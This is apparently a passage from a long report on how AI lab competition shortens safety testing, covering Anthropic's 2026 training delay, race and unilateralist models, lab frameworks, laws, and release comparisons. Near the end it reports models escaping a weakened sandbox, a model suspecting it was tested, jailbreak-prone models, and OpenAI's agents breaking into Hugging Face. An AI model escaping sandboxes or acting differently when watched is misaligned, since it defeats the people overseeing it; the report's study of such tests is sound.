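The delay may have been a very small sacrifice if Anthropic wasn't ready to start the run in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on their post-training, as part of a normal cycle. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also renting computing capacity from SpaceX.AI, for about $3.1 billion a month, and expected full delivery in December. A training run starting in January could use more of this capacity than one starting in November.

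That is only a coincidence of dates, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic was short of chips for the run. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices besides the delay, including moving researchers to safety work. A chip shortage wouldn't explain why it moved more than 100 people out of other jobs, including some who worked on its most valuable products.

### What the share price can show

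Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay, from $91.88 to $106.45. This added roughly $200 billion to the value of a company worth about $1.3 trillion, many times any plausible cost of a six-week delay. If Anthropic had expected such a gain, a company indifferent to safety would have been just as eager to announce a delay, and the delay would be poor evidence of good faith.

A one-day rise in a share price can have several causes, however. MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes after trading closed that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had already risen by about 11% on the previous trading day. On Monday it was up by more than 3% before the market opened. That was some minutes before Axios published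 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), though some traders may have read the essay by then. Tech Trenches puts the morning's rise at about 7%. More than half of the day's gain therefore came later, which would fit with funds buying near the close.

Anthropic's investors may also have liked the passage in which Amodei wrote that the company was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had made this faster. The passage worried shareholders of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, whose shares, according to Mynavi News, fell that day.

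Anthropic's share price was volatile anyway. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports a low of $73.85 on November 25 and a close of $121.04 on December 3, and notes that only a fairly small part of the company's shares can trade freely. Since the prospectus had already disclosed a training delay, investors had less reason to react to that part of the announcement. At most, the rise suggests that they didn't expect the new restrictions to seriously damage Anthropic.

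The reward Anthropic expected is better evidence of its motives than the reward it got. It had decided on the training delay by October 26, before its shares had a market price, and it chose to publicise the delay after the listing. A hope of pleasing investors could therefore explain the publicity better than it explains the delay. A company preparing to sell shares also thinks about investors, but thezvi read the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, which a company would be unlikely to do if it expected caution to raise its share price.

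### Alexander's reply and the sceptics' answer

In October, before the essay appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied to the broader theory that AI companies warn of danger for commercial gain. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he considered the versions about hype, distraction and favourable regulation, and called them all clearly false.

His first argument is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Other people risked losing money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal was a costly signal, since someone who did not believe the warning would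 have signed.

Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would suffer. Third, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be incredibly foolish as business strategy. A company that wants to sell office software does not obviously gain by telling customers that its products might kill everyone and asking the government to regulate it.

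The survey and the resignations are good evidence that marketing departments did not invent the danger, but they are only indirect evidence of why a company delays a particular model. Amodei's record is more relevant because it dates back to 2013, eight years before he founded his company, and so is unlikely to have begun as a sales pitch for it. Still, he could sincerely fear AI and also choose the timing and wording of an announcement to suit his company.

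Sceptics can therefore doubt the pause without showing that Amodei is insincere. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that it had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic draws the line between safety research and research that makes models more capable, and Amodei did not say that anyone would check. In arguing for legislation, he warned against relying entirely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. That warning is also a fair reason not to take his own company's pause on trust.

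thezvi has a more mixed view, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself in the near term and sometimes does not. That fits the record better than the idea of a plot or of a company that always puts safety first.

### Observations that would tell the motives apart

Each suspected motive leads to somewhat different behaviour, so outsiders can look for evidence even when they can't read anyone's mind.

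| Suspected motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding embarrassment | The lab spends the time on faults that customers would notice | It works on dangers that would be hard to trace back to it |
| Advertising | It announces a danger but lets nobody test the claim | It delays quietly, or outside testers confirm the danger |
| Burdening rivals | It seeks rules that cost small companies most | It seeks rules that cost itself most |
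| Covering a chip shortage | The delay ends when new capacity arrives | The delay continues although the chips are ready |

In 2025, Anthropic quietly delayed a model. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, recounts that the company's safety staff warned Amodei that February that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, which took almost a week. The staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

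A week's delay is short enough that a lab indifferent to safety might also have waited, just to avoid a scandal during a funding round. But Anthropic can't have meant the delay as an advertisement if it didn't publicise it at the time. Amodei later called the decision painful.

January 2027 will provide a better test. If the SpaceX.AI capacity arrives on schedule and Anthropic still puts off training because its security isn't good enough, a chip shortage will seem a poor explanation for the delay. If training starts on time, the cause could be either a successful safety effort or a convenient schedule. Anthropic could settle part of the question by letting evaluators confirm when it had planned to begin, how it used its computers in the meantime and which security standards it had set in advance. Evaluators from METR and other organisations already work inside the company.

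These observations would help people predict what a lab will do next. A lab that delays for its reputation will prefer precautions that people can see, and will probably stop delaying when nobody is watching. But a delay can reduce harm even if the motive is selfish. Even if Anthropic held back Mythos Preview purely for publicity, the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox are still gone. A lab with the best intentions could also spend six weeks strengthening the wrong safeguard. Whether a delay prevented harm depends on what the lab and the defenders did with the time, and on what attackers could do in the meantime.

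## How competition shortens safety work, and what agreements and laws change

While one lab tests a finished model, its rivals can use the same weeks to overtake it. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week for 20 weeks. If the lab has no competitors, waiting four more weeks only postpones that $2 billion, which costs about $15 million at 10% annual interest. If a rival is going to launch a better model on a fixed date, the lab loses four of its 20 weeks of revenue, or $400 million. In this example, competition makes the same testing more than 25 times as expensive, so even a lab that cares about safety will probably do less of it.

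### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how far this pressure could go. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first matters. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

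Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can just win by choosing s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower holds back only if the second amount is at least as large, which means that s can be no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

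s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader takes an 80% chance of disaster. It would prefer to be more careful, but the follower would then win by being less careful. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

The main result is that teams cut safety to stay ahead, and that more teams and more enmity can make this worse. When μ is 1 and enmity is complete, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two of five are usually closer together. Larger differences in skill lower the risk, because a team far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. If μ is 4 instead, the chance with two teams is 23%.

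Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities also adds to the danger. If neither of two hostile teams knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of one half (again with μ at 1), and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. A team that can't tell how close the race is doesn't know how much safety it would have to give up to win.

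These percentages are not forecasts, because AI labs don't run one race for a single prize. Several labs sell similar models at once, customers switch between them, and a lab that falls behind may lead again a few months later. Labs can also respond to how their rivals behaved last time, which the teams in the race model can't do. But in the race model, a disaster ruins the winner too. A lab whose AI helps criminals attack a hospital bears only a small part of the damage, so it may be willing to take more risk than the model predicts.

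The result about information bears on a proposal OpenAI made on November 30, 2026, that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI also published its own progress on perplexity, one possible measure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company published the figures although they were commercially sensitive. Labs can't agree on a limit without a common measure. But if they publish the measure and never reach the agreement, each will know more exactly how little safety work it can do and still stay ahead, or how much it must drop to catch up.

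### The unilateralist's curse

Labs could release dangerous models too early even if none of them cared about winning. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning groups each estimate whether an action that affects everyone would do good, and any one of them can take it alone. Whether the action is taken then depends on the most optimistic group, which is likely to have overlooked something.

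If a release would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each lab's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, then each lab has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release is good. The chance that five independent labs all get it right is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one of them releases the model 58% of the time. With ten labs, the figure is over 80%. Something similar happened with the copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy decided to keep his private, but the students at Brown University published theirs.

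The 58% figure holds only if the labs' mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that any of them releases the model is 16%. If their errors are partly shared, with a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 41%. Shared errors therefore make a bad release less likely overall, but when the common test is wrong, no lab will object.

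Sharing evidence helps much more. If the five labs averaged their independent estimates before deciding, the average would be wrongly positive about 1% of the time. With errors correlated at 0.5, this rises to 10%, so labs gain most from comparing results from different methods. For example, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute formed different impressions of whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within its instructions, and a decision based on both sets of tests is safer than one based on either alone.

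Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which a group in this position gives up some of its independence, for instance by discussing the question with the others or accepting a vote. If releasing the model took a majority of the five labs, the harmful release would happen about 3% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would make it even rarer, but if a release would do as much good as the harmful one would have done harm, at least one lab would wrongly veto it 58% of the time.

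The curse is strongest when a single release does most of the damage, as with open-weight models. If a lab hosts its model behind good safeguards, one mistaken release does less harm, and the lab can correct it.

### Rivals in the labs' own rules

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written competition into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025. It covers the case where another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the two levels that require special safeguards, without protections comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but it must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it must meet three conditions:

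- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's model without safeguards raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so strict safeguards on its own model achieve less. Critics saw this reasoning as an excuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concluded that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions.

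The clause is narrower than that. Two labs that both followed it could not push each other's safeguards down, since neither may go below the other. But the least careful developer, who may have no such rule, would still set the level the others have to exceed, and that is easy if the developer has no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but small increases can still compound. If five developers in turn each add 10% to the existing risk, and each considers its own addition too small to matter, the total rises by 61%.

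OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause, and it doesn't have to announce that it has done so. Under the framework, its Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the wording may soon change. OpenAI's September 1 announcement of its findings on Astra still linked to the April 2025 version.

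Anthropic made a larger change when it removed an unconditional promise from Version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

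Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, promises delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
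| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which nobody can tell whether any competitor is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts the worst cuts to safety in this kind of race. Anthropic is still free to delay in that situation, and a revision in April made this explicit. In November 2026, it also put off training its next model when no rule obviously required it to. But outsiders can no longer point to a promise that Anthropic will delay in such a race.

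Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. An employee who defended the change in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions stated it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company was now basically giving up on hard barriers to release and relying on arguments it found reasonable. Both points can be right. Using an escape clause would attract attention, so even one that has never been used gives a company a reason to hesitate, and Anthropic no longer needs one to go ahead.

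### Whether one lab's caution only hands over the lead

The argument behind both changes is that a careful lab that waits would lose customers, money and influence to a less careful one. People would then use a more dangerous model, and the careful lab would have less say over the rules and less chance to study the most advanced systems. President Trump has applied the argument to countries. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports his view that the United States can't slow down because it might fall behind China and other developed countries.

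The case that fits best is Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back the first Claude. According to Amodei, the company lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, and ChatGPT set off the rush anyway that Anthropic had hoped not to encourage.

The events of 2026 fit less well with the argument that when one lab pauses, a less careful one takes over. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position, and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By mid-November, though, it was selling a stronger model. Anthropic was well placed to benefit from these pauses, but it responded by delaying its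 own next training run. No less careful lab took over, though a few months is a short record and nobody outside the two companies knows how much ground OpenAI lost.

That assumes Anthropic is at least as careful as the other lab. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both companies, thinks neither is acting responsibly. If he is right, it matters less which of them is ahead, and neither can easily justify hurrying to stay ahead of the other.

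Rivals also copy some precautions. On September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not others did the same. Sam Altman announced shortly afterwards that OpenAI would follow, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). thezvi credits Anthropic's first framework with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and says legislators in California and New York then put the idea into law. But a lab can publish a framework or host evaluators without losing even a week of sales, so these examples don't show that rivals would match a long pause.

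Whether American labs could pause and stay ahead of China depends partly on the length of the pause. By the estimates above, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading closed models by three to seven months. If every American lab paused for six weeks and Chinese developers kept working, the pause would close between a fifth and a half of that gap. The American labs would still be ahead after one such pause, but they might lose their lead after four in a row.

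The argument also tends to overstate the harm of a pause by including harm from releases that would have happened anyway. If a careless rival will launch in March whatever anyone else does, the only harm from another lab's waiting until April comes from the extra customers, money and influence the rival gains from the delay. These gains are probably small for a delay of a few weeks, but they could be very large for a year-long pause by a single lab.

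### What existing agreements and laws require

A rule that covers every competitor avoids this problem. Suppose that, in the race model, a law forces all teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.5. A leader who is 0.2 ahead of a fully hostile rival can then choose a level of 0.7 instead of 0.2 and keep its lead, because the rival can't go below 0.5.

The labs themselves ask for rules of this kind, which go further than the arrangements now in place. Anthropic suggests in its policy that outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers should judge whether those developers' safety arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national requirements and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

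| Arrangement | What must happen before release | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US access before release | Nothing compulsory; the government asks for access for up to 30 days | Federal agencies | None |
| White House Accord | No set step; companies promise continuing controls and audits | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| California's SB 53 | The lab publishes a safety framework and, by the day of release, a report on the model | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
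| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The lab assesses the risks, judges them acceptable and reports to the EU | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

**US access before release.** President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up the voluntary process. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that developers are to offer the government a model up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to be covered. Tech Times' *Trump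 AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the 30 days are a maximum, not a waiting period. The government gains no power to block a launch.

Under another voluntary arrangement, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed by May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported more than 40 assessments by then. Because the centre tests unreleased models from several companies, it can notice a danger that one lab has found and another has missed. This can reduce the unilateralist's curse without making rivals show each other their work, though the centre can't make a lab act on its findings.

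According to Mondaq, a developer that refuses to take part could still face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation, which might make the process nearly compulsory in practice. The government also has stronger measures available, such as the export controls that cut off Fable 5 a week after the order.

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't hack into other systems. Under the accord, an internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company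 fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord sets no minimum testing period and does not require the auditor to finish before a launch, so a company could keep every promise in it and still release a model the week after training ends.

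The accord's main value may be that rivals made the same promises on the same day, so none of them has to pay for audits that the others avoid. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could matter because competitors who privately agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, and a government-backed process might give them a safer way to coordinate.

**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. Besides a safety framework, these large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessment and of any role outside evaluators played by the time they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert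 the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The law requires a lab to follow its own framework, so how much the law restricts a lab depends on what the lab has promised. In the document it wrote to comply, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough protection. The attorney general could sue if OpenAI released a model it had judged too risky, but OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable. The fine is also small, given that Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity, or a court finding that a lab had misled the public, would probably hurt the lab more than the fine.

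The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a lab from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a real minimum standard, though a vague one. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version follows California's approach of publication and reporting. It is stricter than California's law about incidents, which a lab must report within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and read what they file.

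**The EU code of practice.** The European Union comes closest to setting a condition for release. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A model is presumed to fall in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they have met these requirements. A company that signs its safety chapter must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, and it must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or shortly after in some cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to both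 companies.

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to fine companies since August 2026, and it can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A company whose revenue in each quarter of a year matched Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026 could be fined up to about $2 billion, more than it would gain by launching a few weeks early. But each company still sets its own level of acceptable risk, and a company that isn't ready to satisfy the AI Office can launch outside the EU first.

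None of these arrangements specifies how long testing must last, so a lab in a hurry could satisfy all of them with a quick evaluation. California and the EU do make it riskier to skip testing altogether, because the lab has to put its conclusions in writing and is accountable for them afterwards.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would go further: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies, make developers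 liable for harm their models unintentionally do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need the signature of a president who has said that the companies can police themselves.

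## How the labs' release practices compare

No law or agreement now in force sets a minimum period of testing, so each lab decides how to release a model. Outsiders learn about that decision mainly from what the lab publishes, and labs differ in both how much they test and how much they publish. A lab that publishes nothing about its tests may have run none, or may have run many and kept the results private.

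### Two flagships released eight days apart

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Both labs publish a lot about their models, so these launches are relatively easy to compare.

| Question | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the previous flagship | 69 days | 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's system card, and 50 days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
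| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and Frontier Design | AISI and Apollo Research tested the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra |
| System card | Public within two days of launch | Published on launch day |
| Access | Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted organisations | Paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers at launch |
| Weights | Closed | Closed |
| Earlier models held back on safety grounds | The first Claude (2022), Mythos Preview (2026) | GPT-2 (2019), GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) |

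Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the pair as one model with two sets of safeguards, like the pairs before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the launch. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that subscribers to four paid ChatGPT plans and developers who pay by use could all use the model at launch, so OpenAI did not divide its customers the way Anthropic did.

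The gaps between launches are only weak evidence of how long each lab tested its models. Labs work on several models at once and begin testing snapshots during training, so training and testing a model could take longer than the gap of about ten weeks between launches. The number of testers and the hours they worked would be more informative than the launch dates.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched Astra days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while the two companies were competing for the same business customers. OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The date was commercially convenient, but that doesn't show that OpenAI cut its tests short to meet it.

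Labs choose, for each model, whether to give outside groups access. Kelly (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not let the UK's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its September launch, although similar American organisations got access. Anthropic had never excluded the institute before, and the decision prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. By the November launch, AISI was again testing Anthropic's models before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

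Labs also differ in how much access they give outside testers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses METR's report on the new model. METR tested an early version, so its results may not hold exactly for the one customers use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and its monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can spot bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. Apollo Research also contributed an alignment evaluation.

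Some labs use outside testers without naming them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another company said it preferred not to name the organisations it used. Someone reading only public documents could not distinguish that company from one that had never given outsiders access to its model.

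### What the two labs concluded from their tests

Both labs then had to decide whether their results crossed a threshold. In one exercise, Anthropic had specialists work with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on a scientific problem. Of the 16 people assigned a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

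Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed its conclusion. He described such judgments as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

He objected more strongly to Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up this research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. OpenAI, in contrast, declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement, and thezvi praised the company for admitting it. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to customers.

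The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the labs use different thresholds. Under the April 2025 wording of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "High" if it helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Anthropic reserves its policy's strictest promises for models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. That is a much higher threshold, so a model could meet OpenAI's but not Anthropic's. A customer who compared the two announcements might still wrongly conclude that only OpenAI's model was a concern.

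Anthropic took an unusual precaution against the same danger. According to Help Net Security, it limited what the model learned in training about certain kinds of AI research, such as designing new language models and speeding up AI chips, so that the model was about as good as Opus 5.5 in these areas. This kind of limit also applies to vetted users, who get past many of the filters. However, outsiders can't easily verify it because they have no unrestricted version to compare against.

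The labs changed their filters against misuse in opposite directions that month. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were just as robust. OpenAI tightened the rules on which dangerous requests its new models refuse, after noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak. The drop in blocked requests alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's classifiers had become better at recognising harmless requests or were letting more harmful ones through.

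A good test result can be ambiguous too. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it was also the recent Claude model that most often said it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

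### How outsiders grade the labs

Most other labs publish less than these two, so outsiders have to judge them partly by their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known industry-wide attempt. For the July edition, the institute gathered public documents, test results and survey answers covering 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas against an absolute standard, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where a B is worth 3 points and a D is worth 1.

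*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the practice and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will".

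| Lab | Future of Life Institute: overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Stelling and colleagues: framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | 21% |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | D | No framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No framework |
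| Amazon | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | 18% |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not scored |

The index also covers China's Z.ai, which got a D-, and France's Mistral, which came last with an F. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which is roughly how ready a company is to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. The experts called efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

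Small differences between the grades mean little. If one of the seven experts had graded a company a full letter lower in every area, the company's average would have dropped by about 0.14 points. Only 0.22 points separate Alibaba, which passed, from xAI, which failed. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed.

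The index also partly measures openness. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and experts can't credit a company for tests they don't know about. Mistral said the index did not suit its approach of publishing models for others to download and modify. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and a panel chosen by another organization might have judged existential safety less severely. But that panel would probably have ranked the same three companies highest, because they publish the most and have the most outside testing.

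The evidence for the July edition ends on June 3, 2026. Its grades therefore don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's decision to leave AISI out in September, or Anthropic's training delay in November.

Stelling and colleagues gave even the leading companies low scores, partly because they set an aspirational standard. But they also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. That is three times the median of 18%, so most frameworks fall well short of what other labs have already written. The gaps are often basic. Hardly any company described a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not thought of, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive with a role like a chief risk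 officer's.

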